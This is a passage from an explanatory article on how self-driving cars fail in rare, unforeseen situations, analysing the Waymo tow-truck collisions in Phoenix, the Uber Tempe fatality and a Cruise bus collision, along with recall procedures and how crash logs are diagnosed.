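# Edge-case failures in self-driving cars: how unforeseen situations cause crashes, and how they are investigated, anticipated and repaired

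## How a self-driving car drives, and what counts as an edge case

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, one of Waymo's driverless cars hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all of the driving within set limits, with no human ready to take over. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs robotaxis in several American cities. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles on their own by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Some crashes of self-driving cars come from edge cases, which are rare situations that the system's design,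 training or testing did not adequately cover.

### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a robotaxi is following 25 metres behind another car on a city street at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles an hour, and the car ahead brakes. Engineers usually divide the software's response into stages. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk by the Waymo researcher Jyh-Jing Hwang lists three: perception works out the current state of the world, prediction forecasts how it will change, and planning chooses turns, acceleration and steering. A fourth stage, control, carries out the plan.

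Perception merges raw sensor readings into objects, each with a position, size, type and speed. Waymo's cars have cameras, which pick up colours, signs and brake lights; lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser pulses; and radar, which measures speed and works through rain and fog. Here perception passes on one car in the same lane, 25 metres ahead, slowing, with its brake lights on. A detailed stored map supplies the lanes and junctions, so the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is moving or new.

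The prediction stage estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It typically produces several possible paths with a likelihood for each, since the car ahead might be about to turn. If that car is travelling at 13 metres per second, it will cover 39 metres in the next three seconds at a steady speed, but only 21 if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A forecast that missed the braking would therefore place the car 18 metres too far up the road.

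Planning uses the forecasts, the map and the route to choose the robotaxi's path and speed. Its output is a trajectory, a series of positions with a time for each. In this case the right trajectory stays in the lane and slows at about the same rate as the car ahead. If the braking starts half a second late, the gap shrinks by 6.5 metres, but both cars stop safely. Control then converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle and corrects for small deviations. The cycle repeats many times a second, so a bad forecast at one instant often does no harm because the next one replaces it. Errors that persist are more worrying, as in Phoenix. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traced both collisions there to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move.

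Engineers can build a stage by writing rules, such as "stop at a red light", or by training a model, which means adjusting a neural network on many recorded examples until its outputs match the right answers. Perception is almost entirely learned, because nobody has managed to write rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like from every side. Prediction is mostly learned too. Planning has traditionally combined proposals from a trained model with written constraints, and control mostly uses equations of vehicle motion.

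These boundaries have been fading. Waymo used to run many specialised modules, such as one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green, but has since replaced them with fewer, larger models. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands or a path, without producing a list of objects in between. Waymo has built a research model of this kind, called EMMA. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, show that it takes in camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent motion, and outputs a series of points for the car to drive through.

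The system Waymo uses in its robotaxis falls somewhere between the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component combines the sensor data to produce both objects and embeddings, lists of numbers that carry information between parts of a network without human-readable labels. A slower component, a vision-language model trained on images and text, helps interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this component can signal that the car should turn round anyway. A decoder uses the output of both components to produce forecasts and proposed trajectories, and a separate validation layer checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

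Developers disagree about whether the middle steps are worth keeping. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risk, because even the best models hallucinate and a moving car has no chance to start over. The opposing argument is that every interface designed by people discards information. A list of objects, for example, has no entry for a thing that nobody defined. Waymo partly accepts this, which is why its components exchange embeddings as well as objects. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer, and its validation layer may be less independent than the company's description suggests. The layer is also AI-based, and in the 2025 account the main model generates some of the signals used for validation. A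 collision check needs a forecast of where other vehicles will be, and if it uses the same wrong forecast as the planner, it will approve the bad path.

### Who has to catch the mistake

Many cars on sale today can steer and brake for themselves on a motorway, but unlike robotaxis, they rely on a human driver to notice when the software goes wrong. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rules for advanced driver assistance, these systems only assist the driver, who must watch the road throughout and stays responsible. They are Level 2 on the scale from 0 (no sustained automation) to 5 (automation everywhere) set by SAE International, an engineering society. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3 a human must still take over on request, but at Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody has to.

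The levels describe roles and reveal little about skill. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) specifies that a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made the same distinction more plainly in a since-withdrawn proposal for a voluntary programme, which defined an ADS as performing the driving task without any expectation of an attentive human driver (NHTSA, 2025).

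The maker of a Level 2 system can leave edge cases to the human driver, and the drafters at UNECE acknowledge that these systems are not designed to handle every situation. They also warn that people tend to supervise a system less closely as it improves. The maker of a robotaxi has no driver to rely on. The first global regulation for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, therefore sets a higher standard. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

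### Limits, safe stops and outside help

No company yet claims that its cars can drive everywhere. Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker intends it to drive. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, the draft UN rules require a manufacturer to describe the ODD's geographic limits, the type and condition of its roads, the speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users that the system will meet. Under UNECE's definition, an ADS must manage all the driving situations "reasonably expected" within its ODD without further input from a driver.

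An ODD reduces the number of edge cases a car meets but doesn't eliminate them. A company can keep its cars out of snow or off freeways, but it can't keep badly loaded tow trucks off city streets. The phrase "reasonably expected" also leaves room for argument, since a manufacturer could say that almost any edge case was one nobody would reasonably have expected.

When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it is supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. How the car should stop depends on the place and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might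 halt where it is. UN documents use the name "mitigated risk condition" for much the same thing. Under proposed guidance listed in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. The car could still stop in an unsafe place, and SAE International observed in *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting duties in the UN rules, that manufacturers would not have to report this.

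The car can also send a request to a human, before or after it stops. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, describes remote assistance as guidance or suggestions from a distant operator who does not directly control the vehicle. For example, the operator might look at a blocked lane through the car's cameras and suggest a way round. The computer remains in charge of driving and, by implication, of safety, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman explains in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers and brakes.

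BSI (2023) excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. A person takes too long to understand a scene on a screen to intervene that quickly. Both the safe stop and the request for help normally begin when the software detects a problem, so a car that is confident in a mistaken forecast triggers neither.

### Why a recall is usually a software update

Under the rule printed in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a US manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a notice with NHTSA within five working days. The notice, named after Part 573 of the federal transport regulations, identifies the affected vehicles, estimates what share of them actually have the defect, describes the defect and its risk, lists in order the events that led to the decision, and sets out the remedy.

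When an ordinary car is recalled, the owner gets a letter and takes the car to a dealer. Waymo's recall after Phoenix involved neither step, because Waymo owned all 444 vehicles covered by NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). It had begun sending out a software update in December 2023 and had installed it on every vehicle by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the report. Waymo explained that the recall served to inform the public of the update.

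An estimated 100 per cent of those vehicles had the defect. A bad batch of brake parts might affect a few cars in a hundred, but a fault in a software version is present in every car that runs it. A corrected version likewise repairs every car that runs it. Safety engineers call a fault built into every copy of a design a systematic fault. If the fleet is considered as a single system, such a fault can also produce a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from a single cause.

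Part 573 reports are among the best public sources on how robotaxis fail, but manufacturers write them. In the Phoenix filing, Waymo marked the field for the defect's cause "not reported", so readers can learn that the software mispredicted the pickup's motion but not why.

### Three things that "edge case" can mean

Researchers have never fully agreed on what makes a situation an edge case, also called a "corner case". In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) trace the disagreement to the practice of defining edge cases by example. One earlier classification lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the Level 3 systems that BMW and Daimler have put on sale operate only in traffic jams. Researchers also disagree partly because the term covers three properties that often, but not always, occur together.

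One feature of an edge case is rarity. Any one driver will rarely see a vehicle suddenly cut across three lanes of a freeway, but Waymo's engineers know that it happens and rehearse it in simulation. Rarity also depends on how much one drives. Waymo, whose cars cover millions of miles a week, reports meeting one-in-a-million events weekly. The "long tail" is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but that, together, a fleet meets regularly. If there were a thousand such kinds, and each turned up once in ten million miles, a car would meet one of them every ten thousand miles on average.

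A situation can also count as an edge case because it is out-of-distribution, or unlike the data on which a learned model was trained. Schmidt and colleagues base their definition on this. They call a new observation x, with correct label y, a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of labelled examples in the training set. An unfamiliar object may appear in an otherwise ordinary scene, such as an aeroplane on a city street, or the whole image may change while everything in it remains familiar, as in fog. Fog is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of street images without bad weather, however common fog may be on the road. It stops being a corner case if foggy images are added to the training set.

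The definition is difficult to apply directly. Taken literally, a finite set of images gives zero probability to any image outside it, so in practice Schmidt and colleagues estimate how close a new image is to the training examples and apply a threshold that somebody has to choose. They also consider only perception from single observations and leave change over time to later work. This limitation matters for the Phoenix pickup, which was unusual because it kept pointing one way while travelling another. A single camera frame of it might have shown only recognisable vehicles.

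The remaining property is that nobody thought of the situation. This depends on the developers, and it stops being true once one of them thinks of the situation. The Phoenix case is probably an example. Waymo's engineers had surely considered tow trucks, but the defect described in NHTSA's report requires a towed vehicle whose rearmost wheels are turned well to one side and whose body stays at an angle to the tow truck and does not follow in its track. Waymo did not state whether anyone had considered that combination before December 2023. If someone had, they would probably have tested it.

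A situation can be dangerous even if developers have foreseen it and the data include it. One example is a child stepping out from behind a parked car, which is dangerous because the sensors cannot detect the child through the car.

Robotaxis can also fail in situations that aren't edge cases. Waymo's cars have driven past some stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, a common sight that every American driver learns to stop for. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The resulting recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covered both the driving software and the map.

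How rare a failure seems depends on how narrowly the situation is described. The utility pole collision could also be called an edge case, because although poles are common, a car pulling over in an alley with wooden poles is less so, and with enough detail any collision is unique. Waymo's claim that the failure involving the towed pickup was "exceptionally rare" therefore depends on how narrowly the company described it. The most useful description is the broadest one under which the car would still have failed, because a repair has to cover all of those situations.

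## The pickup truck towed backwards in Phoenix

Most of what the public knows about the collisions of 11 December 2023 comes from Waymo, which described them in its Part 573 report (recall number 24E-013), a blog post and two crash reports to NHTSA. These accounts agree on nearly everything, but because Waymo wrote them all, their agreement does little to confirm them.

### Two contacts on two streets

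A tow truck was driving straight along a Phoenix street in the middle lane, which traffic from both directions shares for left turns. It was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still occupying more than one lane, according to the Part 573 report published by NHTSA.

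Both cars were travelling in the same direction as the pickup, at low speed relative to it, and nobody was hurt. Waymo added in its post that neither car had riders on board.

Companies that run automated cars must report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, and the website Platform Aeronaut reproduces many of the reports. *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7013* closely matches the first Phoenix collision and *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-6878* closely matches the second, although both omit the day and the street names.

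| | First contact | Second contact |
|---|---|---|
| Time (Pacific; Phoenix is an hour ahead) | 10:25 | 10:27 |
| Direction of travel | South | East |
| Waymo car's lane | Left lane, next to the turn lane | Left lane, next to the turn lane |
| Waymo car's speed | 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 23 mph (10.3 m/s) |
| Type of place | Street | Intersection |
| Part of the Waymo car that hit | Front left | Front left |

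The weather was clear, and Waymo marked both cars as inside their operational design domain. The listed times are two minutes apart, which seems inconsistent with the "several minutes" in Waymo's narrative. At 30 mph, the tow truck would have covered a mile in two minutes. It had also changed direction from south to east, probably by turning left.

Two cars hit the same pickup on different streets at different speeds. A map error at one spot or a faulty sensor on one car could explain one of the collisions, but neither easily explains both.

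Waymo described the damage as minor, but it had to report the second crash within days because a vehicle needed towing. The tow does not necessarily mean the damage was heavy, since a driverless car may need one after a modest knock to its sensors.

### Why the pickup stayed at an angle

A tow truck often lifts one end of a vehicle and lets the other end roll. This pickup was travelling backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were rolling at the back. Waymo reported a "significant steer angle" on that axle, meaning the wheels were turned well to one side.

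A trailer with straight wheels swings into line behind whatever pulls it. With turned wheels it settles at an angle. Let θ be the angle between the pickup's body and the direction of travel, δ the angle at which its wheels are turned relative to its body, L the distance from the pivot at the tow truck to the rolling axle, and v the speed. If the tow truck drives straight and the tyres roll without sliding, geometry gives

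dθ/dt = −v sin(θ − δ) / (L cos δ).

The body stops swinging when θ = δ, with the wheels pointing straight down the road and the body at an angle to it. If something pushes the pickup away from this angle, it swings back. With L at 3.5 metres and the wheels turned by 20 degrees, the deviation shrinks by almost two-thirds with every 3.3 metres of travel. A pickup towed round a corner would therefore return to its old angle within a few car lengths, which is consistent with a second collision on a different street.

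A car driving normally can't travel like this, because its rear wheels don't steer and would have to slide sideways. The pickup could, presumably because the tow truck had lifted its rear wheels off the road.

The angle also explains how the pickup blocked part of a lane that the tow truck wasn't in. If a tow truck in the centre of a 3.6-metre-wide turn lane pulled a pickup 5.8 metres long and 2 metres wide at 20 degrees, the pickup's trailing corner would reach about 1.1 metres into the next lane. That is far enough to catch the front left corner of a car driving in the middle of that lane. These dimensions are assumptions, but they show that the reported lane positions are consistent with each other.

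Waymo's post calls the pickup "improperly towed". Steered wheels tend to straighten when a vehicle rolls forwards and turn to one side when it rolls backwards, so a tow operator pulling a vehicle backwards needs to hold them straight. The Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Tow Truck Regulations* (2023) define one device for this, a steering wheel clamp, which holds the steering wheel in position. Someone may have left the clamp off, or fastened it with the wheels turned. Waymo has not said whether either happened.

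In the Part 573 report, Waymo instead used "improperly" to describe the tow truck's driving straight in the shared turn lane. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-751. Required position and method of turning*, a driver may use such a lane only when preparing for or making a left turn or a U-turn. If the tow truck did turn left between the two contacts, its driver could argue that the first stretch was preparation for the turn. That argument would be harder to make for the second stretch, where the truck was again going straight in a turn lane.

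These accounts don't include the tow operator's version of events. The Independent's *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* and the Phoenix station 12News both attribute the claim about improper towing to Waymo. *Incident 640*, in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Waymo's post and two press articles but nothing from the police or the tow company. Its headline also wrongly says the cars hit the tow truck, when they hit the pickup behind it. Waymo told the Phoenix police and the Arizona Department of Public Safety about the collisions the day they happened. The second crash report lists the police as the investigating agency, and the Department can suspend a tow truck's permit, but none of these accounts includes either agency's conclusions.

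Improper towing would help explain why the situation was rare, but not why a car approaching slowly from behind, in clear weather, hit a large vehicle.

### How a forecast can clear a blocked lane

Waymo blames the wrong prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, but it has not published its prediction model. The example below therefore uses assumed numbers, and the real software was certainly more elaborate.

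Suppose the tow truck and the pickup are moving straight ahead at 10 metres per second, with the pickup's body angled 20 degrees to the road. The simplest way to forecast a vehicle's motion is to assume that it moves along its own axis. Rapp (2025), in *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle*, gives the standard equations, in this case for a one-tenth-scale model car:

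dx/dt = v cos ψ and dy/dt = v sin ψ.

Here v is the speed, ψ is the angle of the body, x is distance along the road and y is distance to the side. After 2 seconds, the forecast places the pickup 18.8 metres further along the road and 6.8 metres to the side. The pickup has actually moved 20 metres straight along the road. A lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so the forecast places the pickup completely outside its lane. The error depends strongly on the angle, and at 5 degrees it would be only 1.7 metres.

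The direction of the error made it dangerous. The end of the pickup attached to the tow truck was ahead in the turn lane, and the other end trailed in the Waymo car's lane, so the pickup's axis ran forwards and to the left, out of the Waymo car's way. A pickup moving along this axis would be making an ordinary move into the turn lane to turn left.

Suppose a robotaxi is 10 metres behind the pickup, travelling at 12 metres per second, and will hit it in 5 seconds unless the robotaxi slows. The pickup overlaps the lane by 1.1 metres. The forecast has it moving left at 3.4 metres per second, which would put it clear of the lane in a third of a second, long before the robotaxi reaches it, so the planner does not call for braking.

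A tenth of a second later, the software makes a new forecast. The pickup hasn't moved left, but the new forecast starts from its current position and angle, and again predicts that it will clear the lane in a third of a second. This happens dozens of times. The software doesn't predict a collision until the gap has shrunk to about 0.7 metres, when the car would reach the pickup before the pickup is predicted to clear the lane. By then it is too late to brake, because the brakes take a few tenths of a second to respond. Frequent updates don't correct the error, because the pickup stays at the angle that causes it.

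With a correct forecast, the car needs to lose only 2 metres per second over 10 metres. This takes a deceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice.

A real planner would be less likely to fail this way. It considers several possible paths for each vehicle and leaves a margin around objects, so one wrong path among several shouldn't cause a collision. The car would hit the pickup as it did in the example only if the software left out the true path, straight ahead, or gave it too little weight.

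Waymo's sensors measure how objects move, but its software may still have relied more on the angle of the pickup's body than on its actual motion, partly because the two almost always agree and combining them gives better forecasts. In *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) built the limits of vehicle motion into a prediction network at Uber's self-driving unit. They trained and tested it on data from 240 hours of driving in several American cities. Without these limits, 26 per cent of the forecasts from their baseline network described movements a real vehicle could not make, such as turning too tightly.

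Their limits are based on the fact that "rear wheels can not turn". In their equations, a vehicle can move at an angle β to its own body only while turning at a rate of (v/l) sin β, where v is its speed and l is the distance from its centre to its rear axle. If β is 20 degrees, v is 10 metres per second and l is 1.7 metres, the vehicle has to rotate by about 115 degrees every second. It cannot go straight with its body at an angle, however it steers, so a model of this kind cannot produce the pickup's true path.

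Cui and colleagues said that they modelled ordinary two-axle vehicles and that other types would need other equations. To apply those, a system would first have to recognise the tow truck and pickup as a different type. They also used the two-axle equations in the tracker that estimated each vehicle's current speed and heading. In a system built that way, the error could begin in the tracker, before the prediction stage.

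*MultiPath++* (Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues, 2021) describes a prediction network developed at Waymo that does not rely on fixed equations and can take a vehicle's heading and velocity as separate inputs. It could in principle learn that a pickup pointing one way and moving another will keep doing so. Whether it does depends on its training examples, and pickups towed like this one would be very rare among them.

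Varadarajan and colleagues also observed that nearly all prediction models forecast each vehicle separately. Such a model can predict that a tow truck will go straight while the pickup it is towing goes left. A model that forecast them together could rule this out if it also represented the connection between them. Waymo has not said whether its robotaxis used MultiPath++ or anything like it. These papers show how the error could have arisen in known kinds of model, but the cause in Waymo's software may have been different.

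### Why the second car made the same mistake

The second car ran the same software and met the same pickup at the same angle, so there was no reason to expect a different result. The two contacts were therefore a common-cause failure rather than a chain reaction, in which one failure causes the next. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the first contact caused the second, since the pickup was travelling the same way before and after the first.

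Common-cause failures make repeated crashes more likely than they would be if each car's errors were independent. Suppose one human driver in a hundred would misjudge a pickup towed like this and hit it, and that drivers make their mistakes independently. Two drivers in a row would then hit it in one such tow out of 10,000. If the software also failed in one such tow out of a hundred, but every copy reacted identically, two robotaxis in a row, or even ten, would hit the pickup in one tow out of a hundred. The real odds lie somewhere between these extremes, because human drivers share some blind spots and two copies of a program never receive exactly the same sensor data.

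Both Waymo cars hit the same badly angled pickup that morning, so the two collisions are not independent evidence of how often such tows occur. Waymo has not disclosed whether any of its other cars passed the pickup safely. If several did, the fault was less likely to cause a collision than two hits in two minutes suggest.

In an earlier safety report, Waymo (2020) stated that its cars detect their own collisions and automatically notify an operations centre. It also described sharing changes in the road layout with other cars in the fleet. The first collision might therefore have led to a warning for the second car, but two minutes is very little time for a person to look at the first car's video, identify the moving tow truck as the hazard and steer other cars away from it, and too little to change the software.

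### From the collisions to the recall

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December 2023, four days after they happened. It updated its cars' software between 20 December and 12 January. That was fast by car industry standards, but each car ran the old software for between nine and 32 days after the collisions and could have met another such tow in that time. Waymo stresses in its post that the update did not interrupt its service. The company has not said whether it restricted its cars in the meantime, for instance by making them keep well back from tow trucks.

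Waymo continued to analyse the risk and talked to NHTSA again on 20 December, 17 January, 5 February and 7 February. Its Safety Board then decided that the collisions warranted a recall report. The filing dates this decision "2/7/2023", ten months before the collisions, which is evidently a slip for 7 February 2024. Waymo filed the report on 13 February, the fourth working day after the corrected date and therefore within the five-day deadline.

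The recall of the 444 systems was Waymo's first. The company described it as voluntary, which is accurate in that NHTSA did not order it. But Waymo had already held five discussions with the agency, and in its filing it mentions "points raised by NHTSA" without listing them.

NHTSA replied the next day with a letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), requiring an amended report. The agency asked Waymo to name the component involved, explain how the recalled systems differed from similar ones and show how it had worked out which vehicles were affected, but did not ask for the missing cause. The version dated 16 February supplies the requested details.

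The letter also describes the defect more broadly than Waymo did. In NHTSA's summary, the systems "may inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle", whereas Waymo limited the defect to vehicles towed at an angle with their rearmost wheels turned. An engineer checking the repair would want to know which description is more accurate, because the broader one would call for tests with many other kinds of tow.

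Waymo says its unpublished analysis confirmed the "low severity" of the events. The events were minor, but this was partly due to the circumstances. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the relative speed, so a car closing at 6 metres per second would hit with nine times the energy of one closing at 2. Nothing in the published description of the fault limits it to small differences in speed.

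### What Waymo has not made public

The lane positions, points of contact and repair dates are recorded in documents that Waymo has strong legal reasons to get right. Waymo also concluded that its software's forecast was wrong, but it has not released the path the software predicted for the pickup, or the alternative paths and the probabilities assigned to them. Without these, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the software predicted that the pickup would turn left, pull away or do something else.

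It is also unclear whether either car braked before the contact, because the crash reports give only a single speed for each. Knowing this would help show whether the software detected the danger in the final moments or not at all.

Waymo claimed in its 2020 report that its cars had "independent collision avoidance systems", which would slow or stop the vehicle if the main system failed to respond to an object in its path. The report covered converted Chrysler minivans, an earlier generation than the Jaguars in Phoenix. Waymo has not stated whether the Jaguars had an equivalent system or, if they did, what it did on the day.

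In the worked example, a backup that simply projected the pickup's measured motion forwards would have predicted the collision 5 seconds ahead. But engineers set such systems to act late, so that they don't brake for every vehicle that comes close. Low relative speed makes an impending collision harder to tell from normal traffic, because at 2 metres per second a car one second from impact is still 2 metres away, a normal distance between vehicles in neighbouring lanes. The Phoenix cars may have had no independent check, one that relied on the same forecast as the planner, or one that worked as designed but acted too late to prevent the contact.

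NHTSA has not published a reconstruction that fills these gaps. In 2024 the agency opened an investigation into the same generation of Waymo's system, covering collisions with stationary and "semi-stationary" objects and vehicles. The crash reports it listed when it opened the investigation do not include the two from Phoenix.

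## Finding which part of the system failed

An investigator with the cars' logs could check Waymo's claim that a wrong prediction caused the Phoenix collisions. Detailed logs contain timestamped records of the raw sensor data and the output of each software stage. The investigator compares these records with what happened on the road, working through the stages in the order they run.

### Five questions for the logs

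1. Did the car detect the object? The investigator compares the lidar, radar and camera data with the list of objects that perception produced. If the object appears in the data but not in the list, perception missed it. If it doesn't appear in the data either, something blocked the view or the sensors could not pick it up.
2. Did the car classify and track the object correctly? The log gives each object a label, an identity number and an estimated speed and heading. Signs of trouble include a label that keeps changing, a new number for an object that was already there, and a speed that jumps.
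3. Did the car predict the object's motion correctly? The investigator lays each forecast over the positions that the object later reached.
4. Was the chosen path reasonable given that prediction? The evidence is the set of paths the planner considered, the score it gave each one and the path it picked. A path that keeps a sensible distance from every predicted position was a reasonable choice, even if it ended in a crash.
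5. Was the map or a rule wrong? The investigator compares the stored map with the actual street, and checks fixed settings such as the hardest braking the software may command.

The brake and steering records then show whether the car carried out the commands it received.

The order matters because each stage works on the output of the one before. Suppose a car's tracker loses a cyclist and starts again, and half a second later the cyclist's estimated speed is wrong. That speed leads to a forecast in which the cyclist stays out of the way, so the planner calls for braking too late. Someone working backwards from the crash finds the late braking decision first, and it looks like a planning fault.

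Engineers can find which stage failed by replaying the log. They correct one stage's input by hand and run that stage again. If the output is now right, the fault lies in an earlier stage. If it is still wrong, the stage itself has a fault, though an earlier one may have a fault too.

All of this requires software whose stages have readable outputs. An end-to-end network produces no object list, so investigators can't answer the first three questions from its logs. They can still alter the input, for instance by erasing the cyclist from the images, and see whether the path changes. From this they learn what the network responds to, but much less about why.

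Regulators have a less direct view of the system. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent during its investigation of Waymo, NHTSA asked for the exact software version involved in each incident, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, had any system running in a degraded state, or had detected a potential or actual collision. It also asked how the system handles normally stationary objects that are moving, such as objects on a trailer, and what happens when someone moves a gate or sign after Waymo has mapped it. NHTSA asked Waymo for its own assessment of the causes and demanded all related documents, which might include logs, but did not ask about each stage of the system separately in its itemised questions.

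### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's developmental automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published a timeline built from Uber's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), one of the few public documents that follow a self-driving car's errors so closely.

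| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
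| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. She becomes visible in the dashboard video only about 2 seconds before the collision, so anyone judging from the video would have concluded that the car had not detected her. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that a person could see considerably further than the video showed.

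The failure began in classification and tracking. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had designed it to discard an object's motion history whenever the label changed. It needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after each new label it had only one and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. She was walking across the lanes towards the car's lane.

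That second forecast came from a separate weakness. The software gave objects typical goals based on their type, and for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal was to follow the lane. It gave no goal to objects labelled "other" or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only if it had recognised and tracked the person continuously.

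The planner's choices made sense given these forecasts. At 1.5 seconds, there appeared to be a stationary object partly in the car's lane, so the planner chose to steer round it to the right, the direction in which she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, the software placed her fully in the car's path, and steering round her was no longer possible.

A rule Uber had added to stop false alarms from making the car brake hard needlessly then made matters worse. When only braking beyond set limits could prevent a collision, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervisor took over. After that second, the car would brake hard if that could still prevent the collision, and otherwise would sound an alert and slow gently. The Tempe car sounded the alert and started to slow 0.2 seconds before impact, and was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

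The delay in braking probably wasn't decisive. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Within those limits it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph. A rough calculation from the logged speeds puts the last chance to stop at 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before the delay began. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds with no delay, it would still have hit her at over 30 mph, unless she had moved clear. Full braking at that moment with no build-up would have cut the speed to about 17 mph. The car therefore missed its chance to stop because of the changing labels and wrong forecasts, and the braking limits then sharply reduced how much it could still slow down.

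Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed ideal sensors.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the supervisor's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than any of these faults. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and poor oversight of its supervisors among the contributing causes. A diagnosis by stages explains why the software failed, but investigators have to examine the company to explain why it relied on a single, unmonitored person to catch errors in software it knew was unfinished.

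When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, the software kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When the company reran the crash with software from September 2018, that version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. The company had also changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the result which change mattered.

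### Cruise in San Francisco: the hidden half of a bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The car was travelling at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, a trade news site. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) lists three things that had to happen in sequence. First, the car perceived both sections, in this case as the bus pulled out from a stop. Then the bus moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one. Finally, the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view. The software wrongly treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted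 that the rear section would follow it.

The car's sensors could detect the rear section of the articulated bus slowing, and because the two sections are joined, the front had to be slowing too. Instead of using the rear section to predict the front's motion, the software used the front section, which the sensors couldn't detect, to predict the rear's.

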